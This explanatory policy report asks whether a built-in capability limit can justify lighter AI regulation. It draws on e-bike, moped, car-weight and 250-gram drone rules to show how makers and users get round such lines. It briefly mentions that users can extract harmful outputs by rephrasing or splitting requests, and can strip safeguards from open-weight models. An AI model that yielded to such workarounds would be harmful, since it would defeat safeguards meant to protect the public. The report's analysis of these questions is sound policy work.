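# Capability ceilings as a basis for lighter AI regulation, and how such limits are gamed

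## What a capability ceiling is and why it could justify lighter rules

A capability ceiling is a limit on what a product can do, such as a top speed, a range or a computing rate. Regulators of vehicles, aircraft, weapons and computers have all offered lighter treatment to products that stay below a set limit. This may be an exemption from licensing, a simpler test, an easier export, or a safe harbour, which is a legal provision that spares a party heavier duties or liability if it meets stated conditions. Lawmakers must now decide whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems that cannot do certain things should likewise be spared the duties that fall on the most powerful systems, and how to verify that they cannot do them.

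### A built-in limit and a legal line

Suppose a nursery school fits its washbasins with a valve that keeps the water below 41 degrees. No child can scald a hand, however far they turn the tap. This limit is design-enforced, meaning it is built into the product and does not depend on the user's good conduct, whereas a warning notice on the wall works only if people follow it.

A line is the value at which a product or firm passes from one set of rules to another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, gives the example of the US Fair Labor Standards Act, under which a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Such a business is under the line but has no ceiling, because nothing in the business holds its revenue down and one good December can push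 it over. The nursery tap, by contrast, has a ceiling whether or not any law mentions water temperature.

A legal line and a limit built into a product are easy to confuse in AI, where the best-known lines concern training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Being below such a line guarantees only that a model took fewer operations to train. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) repeats a related warning from earlier work, that a capability threshold by itself does not stop an AI system from running out of control and that a safe operating limit is needed to do so. Exchanging lighter rules for limited capability requires both a legal line and a product built to stay on the favourable side of it.

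*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two claims a developer can make in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The first is that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and only this claim describes a capability ceiling in the full sense. The second is that the system could cause such harm but controls restrain it. This claim holds only if nobody modifies the system to free the dangerous ability or steals the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model.

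The same paper counts training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an intrinsic limit, as it does a lack of ability. That seems generous, because a model that refuses still has the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. In practice, built-in limits vary in how hard they are to undo, and even some that seem fixed can probably be changed.

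### Why a limit could earn lighter rules

The case for lighter rules starts from proportionality. Bommasani and colleagues write that well-designed regulation imposes obligations in proportion to the risk, so that organisations can afford to comply and the burden does not stifle innovation. The United States and 29 other governments endorsed this principle for AI in the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain.

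Risk depends on the chance that something goes wrong and the damage if it does. Licences, operator training and inspections mostly reduce the chance, while a capability ceiling limits the damage. For example, a moving vehicle's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the top speed cuts the energy of the worst possible collision to a quarter, even if the driver is careless or malicious. The core argument for lighter rules is that if the worst case is mild enough, a regulator can stop vetting drivers. This only works if the limit is enforced by design, because a limit that careless or malicious users can exceed doesn't cap the damage they can do.

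Oversight also costs money. An audit or licence application takes roughly as much paperwork for a weak machine as for a strong one, so uniform rules are hardest on small, harmless products. Regulators have limited time too. Bommasani and colleagues point to US banking, where banks with at least $250 billion in assets count as "systemically important" and receive closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Examiners who spend time on village banks have less for these large ones. Finally, lighter rules reward makers for building the limited version of a product, which the public may prefer.

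One gap in this argument is that a bounded harm can still be large, so somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that jurisdictions have converged on the principle of proportionality in AI law, but that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms.

The other gap is that a ceiling limits what one unit can do at one time, but not how many units there are. Lighter rules make the product cheaper, so there will be more units, and the total harm may grow even as the worst single accident becomes less severe. The argument for lighter rules is therefore stronger when people fear one large event than when they fear the sum of many small ones. AI raises both fears. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses help with biological weapons, where a limit on scientific ability could plausibly cap the damage. It also reports that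 companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. A limit on scientific ability would not help those users.

### Choosing what to measure

Nobody can measure "danger" directly, so a line needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. Bommasani and colleagues sort the candidates into four groups and give a precedent for each:

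| What the line measures | Precedent outside AI |
| --- | --- |
| The developer | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| The cost or resources of making the product | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
| The product | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead in any accessible part |
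| The impact | The EU's Digital Services Act puts platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users under greater scrutiny |

A capability ceiling, like the lead limit, applies to a property of the product itself. For AI, this creates a timing problem, because a developer can estimate training compute before training begins but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. A rule about how to prepare training data is of little use if the developer learns only afterwards that the rule applied.

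Outsiders also need to be able to check the number. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when firms decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not, citing an earlier AI policy in New York as an example. They add that risk mostly rises smoothly, whereas a threshold divides it into two categories, and that governments should be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

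### What a line does to behaviour

In a simple example, a product's capability is a single number, and the law sets a threshold at 100. Each additional unit of capability is worth 2 million a year to the product's maker, but crossing the threshold brings duties that cost 10 million a year. Without the threshold, makers would choose different capability levels because their customers and engineering differ.

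| Level the maker would choose with no line | Yearly worth of the units above 100 | Yearly cost of crossing | What the maker builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| 103 | 6 million | 10 million | 100 |
| 105 | 10 million | 10 million | 100 (a tie) |
| 106 | 12 million | 10 million | 106 |
| 112 | 24 million | 10 million | 112 |

A maker that would otherwise build a system with a capability of 101 to 105 stops at the ceiling of 100 to avoid the duties above it. If there are twenty makers, one aiming for each whole number from 91 to 110, six end up at exactly 100, none from 101 to 105, and five from 106 to 110. The width of the gap is the cost of the duties divided by the value of each extra unit of capability, here 10 million / 2 million = 5. Doubling the duties would extend the gap to 110. Raising the value of a unit to 10 million would shrink it to a single step, since almost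 any maker with a reason to exceed 100 would then pay to do so.

Economists call such a jump a notch, and tax law has many. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) states the condition formally: people gain by stopping at the line if their preferred level is above it, but not "too much" above. Real data show a less sharp pattern than the example, because people misjudge their position or cannot adjust precisely. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models the usual result, in which the stretch above the notch thins out but does not empty. Firms with engineers can be very precise, and *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) found carmakers adjusting fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for more favourable treatment.

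A sloping rule would avoid the jump. In 2009 the US Congress offered first-time home buyers an $8,000 tax credit that cut off at an income of $75,000 for single people and $150,000 for couples. When Congress extended the credit in 2010, it replaced the cutoff with a gradual phase-out. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, concludes that notches, or sudden jumps like this one, are the worse design unless a sharp line is cheaper to administer or easier for people to notice. The administrative reason is strong for product safety, because a tax can fall by a dollar at a time but it is hard to see how a regulator could grant a fraction of a licence.

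### Five ways round a line

A maker that drops from 103 to 100 to meet a ceiling gives up some capability, and if the number tracks the danger, the public is slightly safer. The problem is arbitrage, in which a maker qualifies for the lighter rules but keeps most of the capability that the heavier rules target. Arbitrage takes five forms.

Bunching is when products crowd just on the favourable side of a line. By Slemrod's figures, an American couple filing jointly with an income of $30,000 could claim a tax credit of 50 per cent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20 per cent, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600. Slemrod cites research by Ramnath which found that reported incomes clustered around these steps, especially among people with business income, who have more control over the figure they report. Bunching does the least damage of the five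 if the measured quantity is a good proxy for danger, but it matters a good deal if a product just inside the line is nearly as dangerous as one just outside it.

Substitution means raising performance in a dimension the rule does not measure. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon came on the market, giving buyers most of a car at the truck tax rate. He traces this point to the economist Barzel, who argued in 1976 that no statute can cover every attribute of a good, so people shift towards the attributes it leaves out.

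Unlocking is the removal of a built-in limit after a product is sold or released. For example, a parent who finds that the water from a nursery-style valve at home is not hot enough might remove the temperature limit with a screwdriver. The paperwork would then still describe the tap as safe, although the limit is gone.

Pooling combines many units, each under the limit, into a system that exceeds it. In 2010, the yearly property tax in one zone of Jerusalem was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 for larger ones, so the bill rose by about 1,682 shekels at the limit. Slemrod reports anecdotally that some people bought two adjacent flats below 120 square metres and knocked down the wall between them.

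Relabelling means claiming a lighter category by declaring an intended use. Many US states exempt groceries from sales tax but not restaurant meals, and some food shops sell cooked dishes and have tables nearby. A customer who says the lasagne is for home and then eats it there has relabelled a restaurant meal as groceries.

Better engineering of the limit helps with only one of these, unlocking. A valve that nobody could adjust would stop it but leave the other four just as easy, because they exploit the rule rather than the product.

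### How an AI model is made

Where a ceiling on AI could go depends partly on how models get their abilities. The models behind chatbots are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, so developers do not write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages.

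In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet. For text, the model predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from this simple process, and that other techniques mostly harness it. Researchers track how well the model predicts with a score called pretraining loss, where lower is better.

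Post-training comes next. It consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other skills, and that pretraining loss does not reflect any of this learning. The difference can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3, which have capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of that gain came from reinforcement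 learning.

A model's abilities grow again when people put it to use. Some models reach better answers by working through long chains of intermediate steps, which takes more computing power at the time of use. Developers also turn models that answer questions into agents that carry out tasks by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives them web access, memory and control of a computer. They can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computing at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs.

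An AI model's abilities are therefore hard to cap. Developers cannot set a model's maximum skill at chemistry the way an engineer sets a tap's maximum temperature, and models sometimes gain abilities that their developers did not predict. A developer who wants a ceiling has to withhold something, such as data, computing power, a kind of training or access to tools, and then test whether the ability is missing. An ability kept out at one stage can also be added back at a later one. For this reason, *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts training-compute thresholds as a first screen for powerful models, but not as a way to govern what happens after training. The difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards or train the models further on machines that no regulator sees.

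## Mopeds, electric bicycles and cars regulated by weight

For decades, lawmakers have given slow two-wheelers easier rules in return for limits that the maker builds in. They have done so even though owners can alter a moped at home where no regulator sees it, as people can with an open-weight model they have downloaded.

### Which duties the slow classes escape

The European Union (EU) counts a two-wheeler as a moped if its top speed is at most 45 km/h and its motor's rated power is at most 4 kilowatts (kW). Both limits appeared in the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2010)542* (2010), the draft of the present rules. A petrol moped's engine must also be no larger than 50 cubic centimetres (cc). Makers of mopeds still need type approval, an official check of each model before it goes on sale, and riders need a licence, a number plate, insurance and a helmet. The main advantage for riders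 is that they avoid the harder motorcycle test, since EU law lets countries grant a moped licence after a theory exam alone.

Electric bicycles face much lighter rules. The EU exempts one from type approval if the motor's continuous rated power is at most 250 watts, the motor cuts out when the rider stops pedalling, and its help fades and ends before 25 km/h. According to *Safeguarding the European E-Bike Market* (2026), a white paper from the trade body European Cycling Industries, most EU countries treat an exempt bike as a bicycle, so the rider needs no licence, plate or insurance, usually needs no helmet, and may ride on cycle paths. The maker must still meet EU safety rules for machinery, but authorities presume that a bike built to the European standard EN 15194 meets them.

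Most US states sort e-bikes into three classes, all with motors of up to 750 watts. *SB 1167* (2026), a fact sheet from Senator Blakespear's office on a California bill, lists the same exemptions for them, from plates, licences and insurance.

| Class | Motor power | Motor stops helping at | Throttle without pedalling | Licence, plate, insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU electric bicycle | 250 W continuous | 25 km/h | Up to 6 km/h only | Not required |
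| EU moped, including fast e-bikes | 4,000 W continuous | 45 km/h | Yes | Required |
| California Class 1 | 750 W | 20 mph (32 km/h) | Walking pace only | Not required |
| California Class 2 | 750 W | 20 mph (32 km/h) | Yes | Not required |
| California Class 3 | 750 W | 28 mph (45 km/h) | Walking pace only | Not required |

The Class 3 limit of 28 mph is the same speed as the European moped limit of 45 km/h. A machine that counts as a bicycle in California would therefore need a plate and an insured, licensed rider in Germany. The same rider has more than three times as much kinetic energy at 45 km/h as at 25 km/h, so the two jurisdictions have accepted quite different worst cases for bicycles.

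The European figures of 250 watts and 25 km/h seem to have come from a product rather than from any study of crashes. Roetynck, who represented Europe's bicycle dealers at the time, recalls that EU officials took both from the Yamaha PAS, then the most popular electric bicycle, "without much reflection". This is an opponent's account, since she argued against the figures in 1999 and again before the 2013 regulation.

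### How a motor controller holds the limit

The controller of an electric bicycle is a small computer between the battery and the motor. One sensor counts the turns of the wheel, and another detects whether the rider is pedalling and, on better bikes, how hard. The software multiplies the wheel's turns per second by its circumference to get the speed, then sets the current to the motor, reducing it to zero as the speed nears the limit. A wheel with a circumference of 2.2 metres turns about 3.2 times a second at 25 km/h.

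An electric bicycle's motor could usually push it past its speed cap. The cap is set in software, as it is for automated driving systems that work only below a certain speed, and it is effective only if the speed reading is accurate.

The power limit is looser than it looks because it applies to continuous rated power, the output a motor can sustain without overheating. A motor takes some minutes to heat up, so it can deliver far more than its rating while climbing a hill or pulling away from traffic lights. In practice a maker can also put a low rating on a strong motor, because a motor that can sustain 500 watts can also sustain 250. According to Newsio (2025), nearly every e-bike motor in Europe is labelled 250 watts or less, yet Bosch gives a peak of about 600 watts for its newest models, and American motors commonly peak at 1,000 to 1,300. BikeRadar's *Is the definition of an ebike about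 to change?* gives 850 watts for DJI's Avinox motor, with a 30-second boost to 1,000.

By a rough calculation, a rider who puts in 100 watts and weighs 100 kg together with the bike climbs an 8 per cent slope at about 14 km/h with 250 watts of help from the motor. With 600 watts of help, the same rider reaches 25 km/h, the speed at which the motor has to stop helping. On the flat, the extra power makes almost no difference after the first few seconds.

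This is substitution, since the rule limits sustained output and makers raised peak output instead. It has done less damage than it could have because the speed limit still caps the energy of most collisions. The gap between sustained and peak output matters more for heavy cargo bikes, which need high peaks to reach 25 km/h and hit harder at that speed because of their mass.

Some of the industry wants to close the gap before regulators do. ZIV, the German bicycle industry association, has proposed a cap of 750 watts on assistance. Singletrack World's *Who loses out if new ebike rules are introduced?* (2025) lists the other terms, including weight limits of 250 kg for bikes with wheels in a single line and 300 kg for those with parallel wheels. The motor could also add at most four watts for each watt from the rider, or six below 15 km/h. Without such a ratio, a powerful motor lets a rider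 turn the cranks lightly and use them as a throttle, which defeats the purpose of requiring the rider to pedal.

Hannes Neupert, an e-bike specialist, called the 750-watt limit an attack on disabled people, the elderly, families and cargo riders, who need the most help. BikeRadar's *A battle over ebike regulations is causing havoc in the cycling industry* describes the split and cites one insider's prediction that the plan could "devastate" the market. The EU has given the industry until 2027 to redefine its standards.

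### Unlocking and false labels

Riders unlock e-bikes by fitting a device that gives the controller a false speed reading, changing the controller's settings, or using a maker-supplied "off-road mode" that lifts the limit. According to CONEBI (2025), the trade body that has since merged into European Cycling Industries, an unlocked bicycle legally becomes a motor vehicle, so its owner is riding without type approval, registration, insurance or, often, the right licence. The owner can lose private liability cover and face prosecution, and the shop that did the work can lose its business insurance. CONEBI adds that the bike's frame and brakes were not designed for sustained higher speeds.

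Estimates of how many riders do this come from sales and seizures. European Cycling Industries repeats an estimate that German suppliers sold 725,000 tuning kits from 2018 to 2022, or about 145,000 a year. Shoppers in the EU and Britain bought 5.49 million e-bikes in 2022. Some of the kits went abroad or were never installed, and the count omits riders who change a setting without buying anything, so the share of unlocked bikes could be well above or below the few per cent these figures suggest.

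Other machines never complied and are simply relabelled as e-bikes. The same white paper reports that 8 per cent of vehicles sold as e-bikes in France are legally motor vehicles, that Italians buy 20,000 to 25,000 non-compliant "e-bikes" a year, and that Dutch authorities seized more than 16,500 motor vehicles arriving in Rotterdam as e-bikes in the summer of 2024. In Britain, three in ten e-bike owners told a government survey that they had converted an ordinary bicycle with a kit. British police seized 937 illegal e-bikes in the year to August 2024, 83 per cent more than the year before, though that may partly reflect more policing. European Cycling Industries represents makers who compete with the cheap imports, and it drew some of its figures from news reports, but the seizures are hard to dispute.

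There is less evidence on injuries. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Cycling and Walking's *Unregulated and Unsafe* (2025), an inquiry by British MPs and peers, found that most serious safety incidents, especially battery fires, involved poor-quality and often illegal products rather than legal e-bikes. These included throttle-controlled motorbikes that online sellers list as e-bikes, and conversion kits with mismatched parts and uncertified batteries. The findings support keeping regulation of legal e-bikes light, but they don't isolate the extra risk from speed, because the machines that break the speed limit also tend to have bad batteries. La's *Deadly e-bike crashes shaped 3 new California safety laws* (2026) traces one of the state's newest laws to fatal accidents in San Mateo County, but a handful of deaths is too few to calculate a rate.

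### How standards bodies and lawmakers replied

The first response to tuning was to make the limit harder to remove. EN 15194 has included explicit anti-tuning requirements since its 2017 version, and CONEBI reports that battery and drive makers keep updating their protections. Kit sellers update their products as well. Blalock (2024) quotes a California Senate analysis of kits advertised as "completely undetectable" and easy to switch off to avoid unwanted attention. *EMEC-Prototyping develops mobile test bench to detect illegally tuned e-bikes* (Bland, 2026) reports that a German engineering company is building portable equipment to help police catch tuned bikes. A bike might well pass such a test if its rider switches off the kit when they see police.

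California's Assembly Bill 1774, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in July 2024, bans the sale of tuning kits. According to eBikes International (2026), it also prohibits owners from changing a bike's speed capability without replacing its label. A ban on selling kits is easier to enforce than a ban on fitting them, because a seller needs a shop or a website.

A second California law of 2024, the California Legislature's *SB-1271 Electric bicycles, powered mobility devices, and storage batteries* (2024), took effect in January 2025 and defines an e-bike as having a motor that "does not exceed 750 watts of power". Bay Area Bicycle Law's *2025 Brings New California E-Bike Laws* repeats a claim that the law deleted the word "continuous" from the definition. But the legislature's digest gives the older definition as a motor "of less than 750 watts", without that word, so the change looks more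 like a clarification. eBikes International reads the new text as a cap on output during acceleration and hill climbing, whatever the continuous rating. On that reading, an American motor with a 1,000-watt peak no longer qualifies as an e-bike motor in California.

The state then turned to relabelling. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1167, which deals with "e-motos", electric motorcycles that sellers market as e-bikes. Singletrack World puts the peak power of one well-known make, Surron, at 12,500 watts or more. Bicycle Retailer's *California signs into law legislation to differentiate e-motos from e-bikes* (2026) sets out the main changes:

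- The e-bike class now excludes anything that fits the definition of a motor vehicle.
- A moped is any two- or three-wheeler with an electric motor under about 3,000 watts and a top speed of up to 30 mph, with or without pedals.
- A motor-driven cycle may have an electric motor of up to 3,750 watts.
- Riders of either need a plate and a motorcycle licence on public roads.
- Every advertisement must disclose that the machine is a motor vehicle.

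The law also tries to improve the collection of crash data, which would help supply the missing injury rates. Cycling and safety advocates agreed that the law was the best of the session's many e-bike bills, according to Newton (2026) in *Newsom Signs SB 1167, Drawing a Clearer Line Between E-Bikes and E-Motos*.

Other measures restrict riders of legal bikes. Maxwell's *New California E-Bike Laws Include Ban For San Mateo County Youth* (2026) describes a pilot that bars children under 12 in the county from riding e-bikes. A set of bills introduced in New York City in autumn 2026 included a ban on Class 3 bikes. The bike industry fears that concern over e-motos will lead to restrictions like these. Bicycle Retailer's *PeopleForBikes meets with CPSC about concerns over e-motos, battery standards* (2026) reports on an October hearing before the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US product-safety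 regulator. PeopleForBikes, an industry group, told the commission that public confusion between e-bikes and e-motos had already led to a New Jersey law that affected retailers there.

Jenkins (2026) reports in the trade magazine BikeBiz that European makers appealed to policymakers for action in September 2026. Their white paper says many imported bikes reach buyers through online marketplaces with no company inside the EU that answers for their compliance. The speed limit in EN 15194 is of little use in these cases because no authority can fine the seller.

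### Japan's larger mopeds with a power cap

Japan had a different problem, because one regulation made the ceiling in another unworkable. Japanese law long defined the lightest class of moped as those with engines of 50 cc or less, and anyone with an ordinary car licence could ride one. A small engine can burn only so much fuel, so the size limit also restricted power without a limiter.

Tighter emission limits apply from November 2025 to 50 cc mopeds with a design speed above 50 km/h. MLIT's *原動機付自転車の区分を見直します* (2024), a notice from the Japanese transport ministry, reports the makers' view that producing compliant models would be difficult both technically and commercially. One difficulty is that a tiny engine is slow to heat its catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust properly only when hot. Without a further rule change, the limits would have left no new models in the class and taken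 cheap transport from people who hold only a car licence.

An expert panel convened by the National Police Agency recommended changing the proxy. Since 1 April 2025, holders of a car or moped licence may also ride a machine with an engine of up to 125 cc if its output is at most 4.0 kW, roughly what the old 50 cc models produced. Small engines remain legal, but the makers have moved to the new category. Jiji Press' *Honda to Launch New Mopeds Meeting New Emissions Rules* (2025) reports that Honda ended production of its 50 cc Super Cub and cut the output of its 110 cc version so that it qualified. The new version starts at 341,000 yen, and Honda aims to sell 6,500 a year. Jiji Press' *Yamaha to Launch Moped Meeting New Regulations in March* (2026) reports that Yamaha followed with its own detuned model, priced at 259,600 yen.

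Power is a better proxy than engine size for what a moped can do, but the new limit is easier to evade because it is a setting on an engine that can produce more power, whereas the old one was a physical property of the engine. MLIT's *一般原動機付自転車に関する基準の策定について* (2024) therefore requires a limiter whose method and settings cannot easily be changed or released. Under a separate scheme, officials confirm each model's output and label the vehicle accordingly.

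Another difficulty is that the two kinds of 125 cc machine look alike. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (2025) warned that many people wrongly believed a car licence now covered any motorcycle of up to 125 cc. Its flyer for riders, *原付一種に新たな区分基準が追加されます*, tells them to check the maximum output in the catalogue or with the dealer, as well as the engine size. It also reminds them that the old moped rules still apply, including a 30 km/h speed limit and a ban on passengers. Japan thus kept its limits on how people ride instead of relying on engine limits alone.

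### Cars that gained weight to reach an easier target

Japan's fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a reason to push cars above a weight threshold. The government sets each car a target in kilometres per litre, and the target drops in steps as the car gets heavier. Under the rules in force until 2009, a car just below 1,520 kg had a target of 13 km per litre, and a car of 1,520 kg had one of 10.5. Each company had to match the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to a model just below a threshold lowered the average the whole fleet had to meet.

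Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for the effect in government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into bins 10 kg wide and found more than twice as many at each line as in the surrounding bins. To estimate the surplus, they fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the lines and subtracted its value at each line from the actual count. They then estimated how much weight makers had added to the surplus cars, assuming that each had come from the weight step just below. Makers may have moved some cars up two steps, so the estimated weight gains are probably too low.

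| Line | Years | Target just below and at the line (km per litre) | Cars at the line, as a multiple of the number predicted | Average weight added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,020 kg | 2001–2008 | 17.9 and 16 | 2.4 | 104 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 2001–2008 | 13 and 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 2001–2008 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 kg |
| 1,660 kg | 2009–2013 | 13.2 and 12.2 | 4.1 | 65 kg |

Overall, they conclude that makers had added weight to about 10 per cent of models, by 110 kg on average, or around a tenth of a car's weight. The estimate assumes that car weights would otherwise follow a smooth curve, though makers might prefer round or familiar weights for their own reasons. Such preferences can hardly explain why the clusters moved to the new lines after the government replaced most of the old 250 kg steps with steps of about 120 kg in 2009. The smaller gains after 2009 are less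 informative, because the method cannot detect a gain larger than one step.

The extra weight worked against the purpose of the rules, because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to everyone outside them. Using an American estimate of how fatalities rise with vehicle weight, Ito and Sallee put the loss at about $2,000 per affected car and $1 billion a year, with roughly 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. One weakness is that it applies the 10 per cent share of models to all five million cars sold each year, although the data do not record how many of each model people bought.

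One reason for the weight steps was that a single target for all cars would have required far more costly changes from makers of large cars than from makers of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, weight-based targets did better than a single target without credit trading, even after counting the distortion from companies making cars heavier. A single target with credit trading did better still, because it spread the cost without rewarding companies for building heavier cars.

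## Small drones and the 250-gram line

Drone makers have made their products lighter to qualify for looser rules, much as Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to reach an easier target. In many countries, drones under 250 g are exempt from duties that apply to heavier ones. In the United States, hobbyists flying drones under this weight need not register them or equip them with Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position (DroneDJ, 2025). The 250 g figure came from an American committee that had less than a month to choose one.

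### How a committee arrived at 250 grams

In autumn 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that hobbyists should register their drones, so that investigators could trace a drone to its owner after an accident. It asked 25 organisations, including a pilots' union, Amazon, Walmart and the Chinese drone maker DJI, how registration should work and which drones to leave out. The FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) shows how they worked backwards from a fatal injury to a weight cutoff.

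They started with a figure from earlier safety studies: an object carrying 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 per cent chance of killing a person it strikes on the head. They then asked how heavy a drone must be to carry that much energy when its motors fail and it drops. A falling object speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, after which its speed V stays constant:

V² = 2mg / (ρSC)

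Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravity (9.81 m/s²), ρ is the density of air (1.225 kg/m³), S is the area facing the fall, and C is the drag coefficient, which is lower for streamlined shapes. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres (10 cm by 20 cm) and a drag coefficient of 0.3. A 250 g drone then falls at about 25 metres per second and lands with ½ × 0.25 × 25² = 78 joules. Without rounding, the speed is closer to 26 metres per second and the energy is closer to 83 joules, so a drone that lands with 80 joules weighs about 245 g.

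The task force also estimated how often such a drone would kill somebody.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
| --- | --- |
| Flight time between failures | 100 hours |
| Area of the falling drone | 0.02 m² |
| People on the ground | 0.0039 per m² (10,000 per square mile, a dense city) |
| Share of them outdoors and exposed | 0.2 |
| Chance that a hit kills | 0.3 |

Multiplying the last four numbers and dividing by the first gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, or fewer than one death per 20 million hours. The task force's members judged this risk reasonable. It is nearly 50 times the risk they gave as acceptable for airliners, but about a thousandth of the actual risk in private flying.

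This estimate does little to support 250 g specifically. The chance that a hit kills cannot exceed 1, so even if a drone of the same size killed everyone it struck, the estimated risk would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, still about 300 times safer than private flying. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that the task force gave no figures for other weights. The choice of 250 g therefore depends almost entirely on the 80-joule figure and on how fast the drone falls.

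Stockwell and Schulman (2016) disputed both assumptions on behalf of DJI in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*. They noted that a drag coefficient of 0.3 suits a sports car, while a cube has a coefficient of about 1. With a coefficient of 1, a 250 g drone lands with only 25 joules, and a drone must weigh 450 g to land with 80 joules, or 550 g if heavier drones are assumed to have larger bodies. They then reached 1.1 kg by assuming that only a third of the energy passes to the person, although the task force's formula gives about 950 g on that assumption unless the drone's body is made larger again.

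They then traced the lethality figures back through four reports, each relying on the one before, to a 1968 study of American casualties in a nuclear war. Its researchers extrapolated from tests with objects lighter than 10 g to debris of up to 50 kg. They also assumed that the war would destroy the health system, so a tenth of people with superficial wounds would die. The resulting curve implies that police bean bags and baton rounds, which carry 160 to 250 joules, should kill at least 80 per cent of the people they hit, but US Justice Department records from 1985 to 2000 show 8 deaths and 782 injuries.

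That comparison probably overstates the error, because police mostly aim at the body and a falling drone is more likely to hit a head. DJI also stood to gain from the paper's proposed limit of around 2 kg. The correction for drag is harder to dispute, and it alone nearly doubles the weight.

The task force agreed on 250 g for registration only and said the FAA should not use it to set operating categories unless safety concerns required action. The task force had left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them. By 2016, according to Stockwell and Schulman, the same figure had appeared in draft European rules and in reports of Canadian and Russian ones. The FAA later adopted the 250 g limit for its lightest category of drones that may fly over people.

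### Drones built to 249 grams

DJI staff had called the line far too low, and three years later the company built a drone to fit under it. DJI's *Take To The Skies With Mavic Mini* (2019) advertised a 249 g drone in the "safest drone category", exempt in many areas from rules on heavier models. The company has since kept its Mini range at about that weight while improving its other specifications.

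| | Mavic Mini (2019) | Mini 5 Pro (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised weight | 249 g | 249.9 g |
| Camera sensor | 1/2.3-inch, 12 megapixels | 1-inch, 50 megapixels |
| Best video | 2.7K at 30 frames a second | 4K at 120 frames a second |
| Maximum flight time | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Radio range, no obstructions (US settings) | 4 km | 20 km |
| Top speed | 13 m/s | 18 m/s |

The newer figures are from DJI, and the older top speed is from the retailer Dronehouse. The substitution is large, since the camera's sensor has about four times the area and the radio link reaches five times as far. The kinetic energy of a 250 g drone at top speed has also grown, from about 21 joules at 13 metres per second to about 40 joules at 18. But a fall from a height still produces more energy than level flight, and a newer model of the same weight and shape falls no faster than an older one, so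 the 250-gram line protects a person underneath as well as it did before.

Japan set a lower limit. Akihabara News' *Japan Easing Up on Drone Laws* reports that a protester landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office in April 2015, and that by December lawmakers had restricted flights by drones of more than 200 g. DJI made a 199 g Mavic Mini for the Japanese market by fitting a smaller battery. Dronehouse lists its flight time as 18 minutes, two-fifths less than the 249 g version's. DroneXL (2020) nonetheless called it a great sales success.

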